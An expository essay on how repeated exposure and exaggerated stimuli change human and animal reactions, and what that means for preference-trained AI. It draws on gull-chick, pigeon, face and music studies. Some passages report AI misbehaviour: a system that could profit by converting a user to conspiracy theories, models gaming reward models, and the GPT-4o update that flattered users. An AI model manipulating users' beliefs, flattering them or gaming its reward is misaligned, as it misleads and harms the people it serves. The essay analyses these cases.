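# Habituation, mere exposure and supernormal stimuli when human reactions are the optimization target

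## Human reactions as a target, and how repetition changes them

A reaction-based target is an optimization goal defined by how people respond to an output, such as the rating they give it, whether they click on it, or which of two versions they say they prefer. Food companies, record producers and newspapers pursued such targets long before anyone automated the work, and developers now train chatbots, image generators and recommendation feeds on them. But people's reactions change when they encounter the same thing repeatedly. Suppose a viewer has two seconds to compare two pictures of a sunset and prefers the vivid one to the quieter one. The viewer then hangs it over a desk and sees it every day for a year. The viewer's response may fade, deepen or turn into irritation, and the two-second comparison does little to predict which.

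### When approval is evidence and when it is the quality

When a mathematician checks a proof and approves it, the approval is evidence that the proof is correct. The proof was valid or invalid before the review, and a more careful reader can show that the reviewer missed a gap. A song, by contrast, is enjoyable if listeners enjoy it, and no further fact could prove them wrong. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots wrote for the same request. A reader can say which poem is better, but not in the way one answers a factual question such as who is president of the United States.

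The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), set out the extreme form of this view. It holds that a sentiment is always right because it refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas a judgment does and so can be false. But Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton, so he counted only the sentiments of critics who are practiced, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. He also thought they should read a work more than once before judging it, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses the first reading, and some florid kinds of beauty please at first but soon pall. He most trusted admiration that lasts, such as the admiration readers had felt for Homer for two thousand years.

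Both restrictions are needed even if Hume's critics seem snobbish, because a description of something as "enjoyable" is incomplete unless it includes for whom and after how many hearings.

### Reactions as a function of item and history

R(x, h) denotes the reaction to an item x of a person with history h. The history covers how often and how recently the person has encountered x, and how much they have encountered in the same style, since someone can see a generated picture for the first time after seeing a thousand like it. The first-exposure reaction is R(x, h) with h empty or nearly so. The settled reaction is its value after repeated exposure over a stated period, such as a month of daily listening. A single measurement of liking therefore gives the reaction at only one point in a person's history. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, lists nearly the same factors, saying that how much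 a person likes something now depends on how much of it they have consumed, with what variety, and how long ago.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 women at the University of Virginia rated five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous, and then took one home. Twenty-two of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Of these, 14 chose a painting, compared with 20 of the 21 who had written about something else. Both groups had rated the poster they picked at about 8 on a nine-point scale. When an experimenter telephoned some 25 days later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice, at −0.26 against 0.26 in standardized units. The ratings from the session did not show this difference. The sample is small, and the study varied whether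 the women gave reasons, not how often they saw the posters, so it does not prove that people tire of posters they see repeatedly.

Most preference data samples R only where h is nearly empty, because a judge usually reads two new outputs, picks one and goes on to the next pair. Style is a partial exception, because someone who labels outputs for weeks gets to know a model's mannerisms well. Lambert notes that preferences can shift over a long run of labelling while the training treats every label as independent.

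*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution about aiming for the settled reaction. It ties a person's evaluations to a "cognitive state", which is similar to h but broader, since it also includes beliefs and emotions, and which an AI system's actions can alter. In one example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values each exposure at −100, but values it at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it has more than two steps to make up for the initial loss.

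Scoring every step by Bob's initial state avoids this, but the same rule would have a therapy chatbot encourage unhealthy patterns of thought in a user who endorsed them at the start. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing among a person's successive preferences. Each either rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many settings, the only optimal behaviour was to do nothing. The stakes are lower for songs and pictures, but here too more data will not settle whether to use the reactions of a new listener or those of one whose taste has been shaped by thirty hearings.

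### How repetition changes a response

Psychologists have several names for what happens as h grows, and the differences between them matter for what a designer should expect.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. The standard definition, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or sense organs, which experimenters can check for by changing the stimulus. In an experiment in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and they did so less and less over half an hour. When the same action began to switch on a light at the rear instead, their responding rose above its earlier baseline, so exhaustion had not caused the decline. Habituation can set in and pass quickly. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*,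 fruit flies that had stopped jumping at an odour were back to their original level about 60 minutes after the last trial. A new stimulus revives the response more the more it differs from the old one, according to the model in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, so a new picture in an overused style might revive the response only a little.

Satiation is a drop in enjoyment after recent consumption. With food it can take only a couple of minutes, which Redden points out is too fast for digestion to be the cause. Time and variety usually undo it, but the time needed varies widely. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, while people who had heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had recovered little even three weeks later. Satiation is hard to separate from habituation. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*,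 describe the prevailing view that habituation makes a food one has just eaten less pleasant relative to foods one has not eaten. Memory also seems to matter, since people with amnesia satiate less. Still, habituation can affect any response, including a jump or a lever press, whereas satiation concerns enjoyment.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness or pleasure toward an earlier level after a lasting change. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reviewed research on it in areas as varied as imprisonment, bereavement, wealth and cosmetic surgery. Adaptation dampens distress as well as pleasure, typically over months or years. Because the new circumstance stays in place, there is no pause in which the old intensity could return. In the usual formula, a person's reference level drifts toward what they now experience.

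Repeated exposure alone can also make people like something more. This is the mere-exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc made famous in 1968. Redden describes people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less by the end but came to like it more.

Finally, novelty decay is the loss of whatever part of a response was due to newness. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, measured it among a million users of Digg, a website where readers voted for news stories. In a later presentation, Huberman (2010) put the half-life of attention there at 69 minutes. That figure describes a crowd's attention, not one reader's liking. For a single person the loss is close to permanent, because nobody can see something for the first time again unless they forget it, so rest helps much less than new items do.

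Several of these processes can act on one item at once, so a song can gain from familiarity while it loses its surprise. In their review, *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) conclude that the overall effect of repeated exposure is typically to reduce enjoyment. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes between people whose enjoyment stays flat, those whose enjoyment declines steadily, and those for whom it declines fast from the outset, so an average over all of them may describe hardly anyone. Asking judges to forecast their enjoyment doesn't solve the problem, because their forecasts can be wrong in either direction. The yogurt eaters were too pessimistic, while in other research that Redden cites, people underestimated how quickly they would tire of a product once they owned it.

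### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for training AI models on human approval. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a good poem. It starts with a model that can already follow requests.

The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks one. Some interfaces offer an eight-point preference scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss. Ordinary users supply such data too. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert, such companies use the users' selections to train their models further.

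The next step turns wins and losses into scores. The Bradley-Terry formula gives every output a score r and ties the scores to the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% probability of winning, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The better of two dull poems is therefore as likely to win its comparison as a great poem with the same lead over its rival.

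Developers then train a reward model to produce these scores for outputs that no human has judged. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, training lowers −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected output higher.

In the last step the reward model takes the judges' place. The model in training generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To stop the model from changing too much, developers subtract a penalty:

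training reward = r(x) − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is large when the new model often produces things that the starting model would almost never produce. The number λ sets how heavily the distance counts.

The score r(x) depends only on the request and the output, while R(x, h) also depends on the history of the person who receives them. The score roughly estimates an average over judges, most of whom are seeing that kind of output for the first time. The penalty does not correct for an audience growing tired of something, because it measures only distance from an earlier model. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most RLHF pipelines still train a single reward model on pooled preferences, and new kinds of preference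 typically require new data and retraining. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns more generally that a system aligned to a snapshot of people's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term values.

### Three ways for a reaction-based target to go wrong

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. When the target is a reaction, this can happen in three ways, and cases from gull chicks to chatbots involve at least one of them.

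A reward model can give a high score to an output that people dislike as soon as they see it. Lambert mentions models that learned to repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model favoured them, and image generators can likewise raise an aesthetic score while their pictures get visibly worse. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed how this failure develops by splitting a set of human comparisons in half, training one reward model on each half, and optimizing a language model against only one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Developers can catch this failure by showing the outputs to people.

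That check is useless when people's reactions are real but caused by exaggeration. R(x, h) is then as high as the score predicts, because x amplifies a feature people respond to, and a fresh panel of judges will respond to it too. Whether this is a failure depends on what the reaction was for. If sweetness matters as a sign of ripe fruit, a sweet with no fruit in it fails from the first bite. If the goal is enjoyment itself, an exaggerated song that people go on enjoying is a success, and any objection has to identify a drawback elsewhere or show that the enjoyment wears off.

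In the remaining case, the reaction changes with exposure. When a reaction wears off, R(x, h) is high while h is empty and falls as exposures accumulate in h. The reverse error is harder to notice. An item that people would have come to love loses its first comparison, and training steers away from it. A developer can detect either problem only by measuring the same people's reactions again later.

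A single product can have more than one of these problems at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it four days later, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Part of the training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That explanation concerns h, but the post gave no figures on whether users who first enjoyed the flattery later tired of it. A lasting taste for exaggerated praise would fit the episode equally well.

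## Gull chicks, pigeons and caricatures: responses to exaggerated features

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that provokes a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response is adapted to. Biologists described such stimuli in birds and fish decades ago, and a chatbot's flattery might be one too. The best-known example comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on how newly hatched gulls beg for food.

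### Tinbergen's models

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on its lower half. A chick pecks at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. Chicks also peck at dummy heads, so an experimenter can change one feature of a head at a time and count the pecks. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, described an early test in which the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe used yellow paint to cover the red patch on one of two stuffed gull heads. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen's own experiment used cardboard heads with patches in several colours and positions.

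He thought that an innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin, because the young bird's breast is brown. If so few features matter, an experimenter can exaggerate them and leave out the rest.

Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck tested exaggerated features on gull chicks in 1950. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, recounts that a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than a normal one, and that a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip was the most effective object, though it hardly resembled a gull.

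Oversized eggs had a similar effect on adult birds. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant egg rather than its own. Other birds, whose eggs are small and pale blue with grey speckles, chose to sit on huge, bright blue plaster dummies with black dots. This is a clearer failure than a chick wasting a few seconds pecking at a rod, because a bird that incubates plaster may lose its brood.

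### The black patch

The chicks' preference for red became a textbook result, although Tinbergen's original data did not show it. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited* that the chicks in his 1948 report pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later attributed this result to having presented the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted his figures to allow for it.

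Tinbergen's later accounts described an experiment he never carried out, in which the chicks saw all the models equally often. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recounts that the original data sheets and cardboard models stayed in Leiden when Tinbergen left for Oxford, and that ten Cate noticed they did not match the published story. In a separate essay, ten Cate traced how the descriptions of the method and outcome departed further from the data with each retelling.

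Students on ten Cate's course suggested repeating the experiment, and the group ran both versions with replicas of the old models. The red patch ranked first when they showed every model equally often, but not when they showed it more often than the others. The ranking of the other models stayed the same. The extra showings had disproportionately reduced the chicks' interest in red, so Tinbergen's correction was about right, even though he had presented it as an experiment.

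In R(x, h) terms, the two versions used the same items but gave the chicks different histories, which was enough to change which item got the strongest response. Anyone who compares responses to an advert that runs every day with responses to one that runs once a week risks the same error.

### What makes the rod effective

Ten Cate's group tested the patches but not the rod. Ross-Smith tested the rod on lesser black-backed gulls, a close relative of the herring gull, using 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, they pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times, 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked at a card model of an adult's head. The difference was clearly statistically significant, whereas Tinbergen and Perdeck had not tested their result statistically.

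To find out which of the rod's features were responsible, Ross-Smith showed 22 other chicks ordinary model heads, each with one of those features added.

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Rod with all four features | 20.9 |

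The gains from the individual features add up to about 10.9 pecks, close to the rod's total lead of 10.5. Most of that lead came from the stripes.

The size of the effect was less stable. In a further test, another 22 chicks saw heads that each had three of the four features. The rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, nearly double its score in the earlier test. The difference between them was not significant. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing several highly attractive models had made the chicks peck more in general. The comparison between tests is loose because they used different chicks, but it runs against the intuition that an ordinary thing must seem less attractive beside an exaggerated one.

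More exaggeration did not always strengthen the response either. According to *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, the size of a parent's spot strongly influences how intensely chicks beg, within the natural range. But when Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod, pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to about 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm.

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the patch long. Ross-Smith built a model of that view, and chicks pecked at it no more than at a head in profile. The rod also has white stripes, which a chick would have little reason to look for in a parent, since no large white-headed gull has them on its bill. But young chicks do eat segmented worms, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peeped at model heads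 but stayed fairly quiet while pecking at rods. The rod may therefore be closer to an exaggerated worm than to an exaggerated parent. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that the rod happens to excite the chick's nervous system for no useful reason, so the strength of the response alone does not show which natural object it evolved for.

Results from related birds are mixed. In *Response of Franklin's Gull Chicks*, Collias and Collias offered 17 chicks a red and a green bill together, and the chicks pecked 2,105 times at the red and 492 times at the green. Adult Arctic terns have a plain red bill in the breeding season, but Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip, the adults' winter colouring. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that an extremely long, thin bill had no clear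 advantage over the standard one. The natural stimulus is often not the most effective one possible, but the change that improves on it differs between species.

### Peak shift

Gull chicks respond to the rod without training. Learning can produce a similar bias, known as peak shift. After an animal learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, it responds most strongly to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does.

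Hanson (1959), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, demonstrated this with pigeons. The birds first learned to peck at a disc for food when it was lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Some groups then learned that a second, longer wavelength brought no food. This was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group. A control group had no such training. Hanson then showed all the birds a range of colours without giving any food and counted their pecks. The control group pecked most at 550 nm. The birds that had learned to reject 555 or 560 nm pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour they had never been fed for pecking. The shift was smaller when the unrewarded colour was farther from 550 nm.

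The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response is the first tendency minus the second. Suppose that the rewarded colour lies at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded one at 1, that both tendencies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the inhibitory curve is half as high:

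response(x) = exp(−x² / 2) − 0.5 × exp(−(x − 1)² / 2)

The response is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 at the rewarded colour and 0.61 − 0.50 = 0.11 at the unrewarded colour. It reaches its maximum, 0.74, at about x = −0.29, beyond the rewarded colour.

The peak would also shift with other numbers. The first curve is flat at the rewarded colour, where it peaks, so a small step in either direction barely lowers it. The inhibitory curve is sloping there, so a small step away from the unrewarded colour reduces inhibition by more. Moving the unrewarded colour from 1 to 2 puts the peak at only −0.11, in line with Hanson's finding that the shift shrinks as the two colours get further apart.

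A known weakness of Spence's account is that it explains where the peak moves but not how high it is. Subtracting one curve from another can only lower the response, so the model's new peak is 0.74, below the original 1. But Hanson's pigeons with discrimination training pecked more at their peak than the control birds did at theirs.

It also predicts a limit to exaggeration. The best stimulus produces a response only about 6% stronger than the rewarded one does, and at x = −2 the response has dropped to 0.13. An animal that had learned only a direction, such as "longer is better", would have no such limit. Similarly, a reward model can give its highest scores to outputs more extreme than any that a judge approved, and how much more extreme depends on whether it has learned something like a peak or something like a direction.

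Ross-Smith notes that some researchers treat peak shift and supernormal responses as essentially the same thing, while others use "supernormal" only for innate biases. In both cases, the animal learned or inherited a way to distinguish the stimuli that it or its ancestors encountered. This did not prepare it for artificial stimuli such as the painted knitting needles that Ross-Smith used for some of the rods.

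### Art as caricature

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein applied peak shift to art in *The Science of Art* (1999), where they proposed eight laws of artistic experience. They compared artists to caricaturists, who in effect subtract the average face from a politician's face and amplify the differences. They argued that a medieval Indian bronze of the goddess Parvati similarly exaggerates the differences between female and male bodies, and that Van Gogh exaggerated colour. They suggested testing this by measuring whether caricatures make viewers' skin sweat more than photographs do.

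The art historian Ernst Gombrich objected in 2000 that even on a short visit to a great museum, a visitor would find few works that obey the proposed laws. The philosopher John Hyman, in *Art and Neuroscience* (2010), argued that the account of the bronze confuses the sculpture with the woman it represents. An explanation of why men like exaggerated female bodies would apply just as well to a pin-up, so it cannot explain what is good about the bronze as art.

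The comparison with animal learning is also loose. Hanson's pigeons shifted their responses because a neighbouring colour had gone unrewarded, and the direction of the shift depended on which colour that was. It is hard to identify an equivalent of the unrewarded colour for someone looking at a Van Gogh.

Ramachandran later separated two principles in Scientific American's *Extreme Function*. In peak shift, an artist or experimenter exaggerates an identifiable feature, such as the length of a rectangle. Under what he calls the gull chick principle, a stimulus that exaggerates nothing obvious excites the brain because of quirks in the brain's wiring. (The article describes Tinbergen's rod as yellow with red stripes, but it was red with white ones.) The distinction is reasonable for gulls, but it makes the theory of art very hard to refute, because any successful picture can be counted under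 one principle or the other, depending on whether it exaggerates something.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a caricature can look more like someone than an accurate drawing does. In *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (1987), Rhodes, Brennan and Carey used a computer to exaggerate line drawings of people their participants knew. The participants recognized the caricatures faster than the accurate drawings, and on average they judged a mild exaggeration of about 16% to be the best likeness. The results provide little evidence about enjoyment, since people can recognize a face quickly without wanting to look at it.

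### Faces and neurons

Perrett, May and Yoshikawa tested liking directly in *Facial Shape and Judgements of Female Attractiveness* (1994). They blended photographs of 60 young women into an average face, and the 15 rated most attractive into a second face. A computer measured how the second face differed in shape from the first and increased the differences by half. British and Japanese raters preferred the attractive blend to the average one, and the exaggerated version to both. The exaggerated version had larger eyes, higher cheekbones and a thinner jaw.

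People preferred the exaggerated face to the blend of 15 faces it was based on, much as Spence's curves would suggest. But the exaggerated face may not have been supernormal in the strict sense. Blending pulls every feature toward the middle of the group, so some real women probably have larger eyes and thinner jaws than the blend. A stricter test would compare the exaggerated face with the most attractive real one.

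Two studies of monkeys did make that kind of comparison, though for brain cells rather than preferences. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial neural network that predicts how cells in a visual area called V4 respond to pictures. They adjusted images pixel by pixel to raise the predicted response of one recording site, then showed the results to macaques. At a typical site, the best synthetic images raised firing about 40% above the highest level the natural images had produced.

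Ponce and colleagues, in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), worked without a predictive model. An image generator produced a set of pictures, and the experimenters recorded how strongly a cell in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex fired at each. An algorithm then recombined the most effective pictures into a new set, and the experimenters repeated the cycle. The final images often made the cell fire more than any of a large collection of natural photographs did. Some contained shapes like faces or bodies, and others were unrecognizable.

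This procedure closely resembles preference training, with a single cell's response in place of human judgments. It shows that optimizing against a biological response can produce images that, like the striped rod, nobody would have thought of as exaggerations. But a cell's firing rate does not measure enjoyment, and neither study tested whether the monkeys liked the images.

### From animals to people

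Much of the popular discussion of supernormal stimuli in people goes back to *Supernormal Stimuli*, by the psychologist Deirdre Barrett. She argues that human instincts evolved for life on the savannah and now respond to artificial triggers stronger than anything found there. Her examples include sweets, pornography, television, stuffed animals with huge eyes and propaganda about menacing enemies. She partly blames such triggers for obesity and the wars of the past century.

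The experiments in her own summary of the book are all on animals. Birds sit on dummy eggs, male sticklebacks attack dummies with extra-red bellies, and male butterflies court a rotating striped cylinder. The human examples follow by analogy. To test one of them properly, a researcher would need to name the natural stimulus and the feature that the artificial version exaggerates, then compare people's responses to both. The face study comes close to this, and a similar test is possible with food, since a manufacturer can vary the sugar in a drink and measure how much people like each version. For war, it is unclear what the natural stimulus would be or which response to measure.

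Costa and Corazza (2006) measured 776 painted portraits and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips than in photographs of people of the same age and sex. When they asked 42 art students to draw themselves, the students enlarged their own eyes and lips. This is good evidence of what artists produce, but it does not establish that viewers like the portraits more because of the exaggeration. Similarly, the oversaturated colours of many generated images do not by themselves prove that people prefer such colours.

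Barrett believes that people can resist supernormal stimuli because a large brain allows self-control, which the animals in the experiments lack. Yet the animals' responses changed even without self-control. The chicks that ten Cate and colleagues tested lost interest in the red patch when they saw it too often. In Ross-Smith's first test, chicks pecked significantly less at the third model they saw than at the first, whichever model it was, perhaps because they were getting used to the test. But over the first two days of life, older chicks pecked at the rod more than younger ones did, probably because their coordination had improved. No comparable measurements exist for the exaggerated faces, which Perrett's raters judged without weeks of exposure to them.

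## Pictures, songs and poems met again and again

In his mere-exposure experiments, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed students photographs of strangers up to 25 times each, and they generally liked a man more the more often they had seen his face. More than a hundred later experiments have found a similar rise in liking. Researchers still disagree about what causes it and whether liking falls again with further repetition.

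### Turkish words and yearbook faces

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) first asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the word that most students chose was also the more common one in print. Frequent use might make a word seem better, but people might also write more about good things, so he then ran experiments in which he set the frequency himself.

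In Zajonc's first experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce seven-letter nonsense words that he told them were Turkish. They saw each word 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, for about two seconds each time. Zajonc rotated the words, so that one person's most frequent word was new to someone else. He then told people that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them no more than twice. In a second experiment, people looked silently at Chinese-like characters, and 11 of the 12 characters showed the same pattern. He asked about liking directly only in the experiment with photographs from a university yearbook, where the pattern held for 9 of 12 faces.

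The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Going from 1 to 5 exposures therefore adds about as much as going from 5 to 25, and a few more exposures to something already familiar add almost nothing. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which their participants might already have encountered thousands of times.

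A logarithmic curve never falls, but 25 exposures in one session are few compared with a year of seeing a poster over a desk. Zajonc asked whether liking starts to fall after some number of repetitions but left the question to later research.

### Where the rise stops

Robert Bornstein pooled two decades of such experiments in a 1989 meta-analysis. According to Mrkva and Van Boven's *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (2020), he found that exposure had a moderate effect on liking when experimenters mixed many items in one sequence, and no significant effect when people saw a single item over and over. Cutting (2003) reports from the same literature that exposure raised liking only weakly when people gave their ratings soon afterwards, and more strongly when up to two weeks had passed. Cutting also reports that complex items gained more from exposure than simple ones in six of nine published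 studies.

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, looked at the shape of the curve, using 268 curves from 81 articles. They found a positive slope and a negative squared term, which corresponds to an equation of this form, where n is the number of exposures:

liking = a + b × n − c × n²

When b and c are both positive, liking rises at a slowing rate, peaks at n = b / 2c and then falls. This inverted U appeared for things people looked at but not for things they listened to. It also appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, but not at durations in between.

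A negative squared term does not by itself show a decline. Zajonc's logarithmic curve flattens but never falls, yet fitting the equation above to it would also give positive values for b and c. The fit demonstrates a decline only if experimenters tested numbers of exposures well beyond the peak.

### Rival explanations

Zajonc thought liking rises with repeated exposure because wariness fades. An animal cannot know whether something new is dangerous, and a young raven will stare at an unfamiliar bottle from a high perch for hours before approaching it. Each harmless encounter weakens the fear. As evidence, Zajonc measured how much people's skin conductance jumped when a nonsense word appeared. The jumps shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures, while a word introduced late in the session still produced a large one. But habituation would shrink the jumps whether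 or not the original response was fear.

Another explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process something they have met before. In one version, the ease itself is pleasant. In another, people notice that an item is easy to take in and wrongly conclude that they like it. If the second version is right, exposure should increase liking most in people who do not realize they have seen the item before. But Mrkva and Van Boven point to recent research suggesting that the effect is small or absent in such people.

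Neither explanation accounts for a decline in liking, since further repetition should only make an item safer and easier. Many psychologists therefore add a second process, boredom, which builds slowly and eventually outweighs the gain. This fits Bornstein's findings well, because boredom has less chance to build when items are mixed together or shown some days apart. But the account is hard to refute, because the speeds of the two opposing processes are unknown and a researcher can therefore explain almost any curve after seeing it.

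Mrkva and Van Boven questioned whether liking depends on the absolute number of exposures. They compared older experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated those characters 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow had appeared three times, 0.20 when others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others had appeared 243 times. Because these ratings came from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own. Some participants saw items 1, 3 or 9 times, and others saw items 9, 18 or 27 times. When an item shown nine times was the most frequent one, people liked it more than when it was the least frequent. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

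Their explanation is that a relatively frequent item stands out from its neighbours, and people like what stands out. In another experiment, participants rated how much each item had stood out, how easy it was to process and how uneasy it made them. Ratings of how much an item stood out accounted for about three times as much of the gain in liking as either of the other ratings. That comparison relies on people's reports of their own perception, which they gave even for items that had not been in the slideshow. A further experiment is more convincing because it left exposure out. Making one item a darker or lighter grey than those around it was enough to raise liking.

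If the effect depends on relative exposure, an advert gains by running more often than its rivals, so the gain disappears when they all run more often. Relative exposure had the opposite effect on ten Cate's gull chicks, which lost interest in the patch they saw most.

### Berlyne's theory of arousal

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed an explanation for both the rise and the fall. In his account, a stimulus has arousal potential, the power to excite through novelty, complexity, surprise or intensity, which drives two systems in the brain. The reward system responds to fairly weak stimulation and then levels off. The aversion system needs stronger stimulation to start but eventually becomes more powerful. Pleasure is reward minus aversion. A very dull stimulus triggers neither system, a moderately exciting one triggers mostly reward, and an overwhelming one is unpleasant.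 Pleasure therefore follows an inverted U as arousal potential increases, a pattern psychologists also call the Wundt curve.

To see how this works, suppose that both systems follow the S-shaped curve S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), that reward is half active at an arousal potential of 3 and aversion at 6, and that aversion is one and a half times as strong:

pleasure(a) = S(a − 3) − 1.5 × S(a − 6)

Pleasure peaks at 0.56 when a is about 4.2, and it drops below zero at about 6.6.

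Novelty and surprise contribute to arousal potential. Each hearing of a song makes the next one less surprising, so the song moves left along the curve. If it starts to the left of the peak, listeners like it less with each hearing. If it starts to the right, they like it more until it reaches the peak, and less after that. Suppose that every ten hearings lower arousal potential by one point, and that a simple song starts at 4 and a difficult piece at 7.

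| Hearings so far | Pleasure from the simple song | Pleasure from the difficult piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Listeners strongly prefer the simple song to the difficult one in the first comparison, but by the twentieth hearing they no longer do. In reality, this preference would probably fade more slowly, because a difficult piece stays complicated even after it stops being new.

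Madison and Schiölde (2017) describe the same idea from the listener's side in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*. They treat listening as a kind of training, so the level of complexity a person enjoys most should rise with practice. They also suggest that the music industry may benefit when listeners get bored quickly. Simple songs attract more listeners at first and lose them sooner, which is good for sales as long as new songs are cheap to make.

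### The evidence from music

Some old results seem to fit Berlyne's prediction. In 1924, Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to their students once a week for 25 weeks. Liking for the classical records rose and liking for the jazz did not change, which is roughly what the theory implies if the classical music was more complex. Zajonc, who recounts the study, gave little weight to this kind of research because teachers usually ran it in their own classes, often told the students beforehand which music they themselves preferred, and let students call out their opinions.

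Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from 115 years of research. They judged 50 compatible with an inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. They concluded that the curve describes a lot of data even if Berlyne was wrong about the role of arousal.

The count of 50 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chmiel and Schubert accepted a "segmented" inverted U. A study can fit the left side of the curve if liking only rises, or the right side if liking only falls. Only something like a dip in the middle would contradict the model. The review also covered both complexity and familiarity, which may affect liking differently. In Chmiel and Schubert's *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, 94 people heard five pieces ten times each over three weeks. Liking followed an inverted U for complexity and unusualness, but rose in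 a straight line with familiarity.

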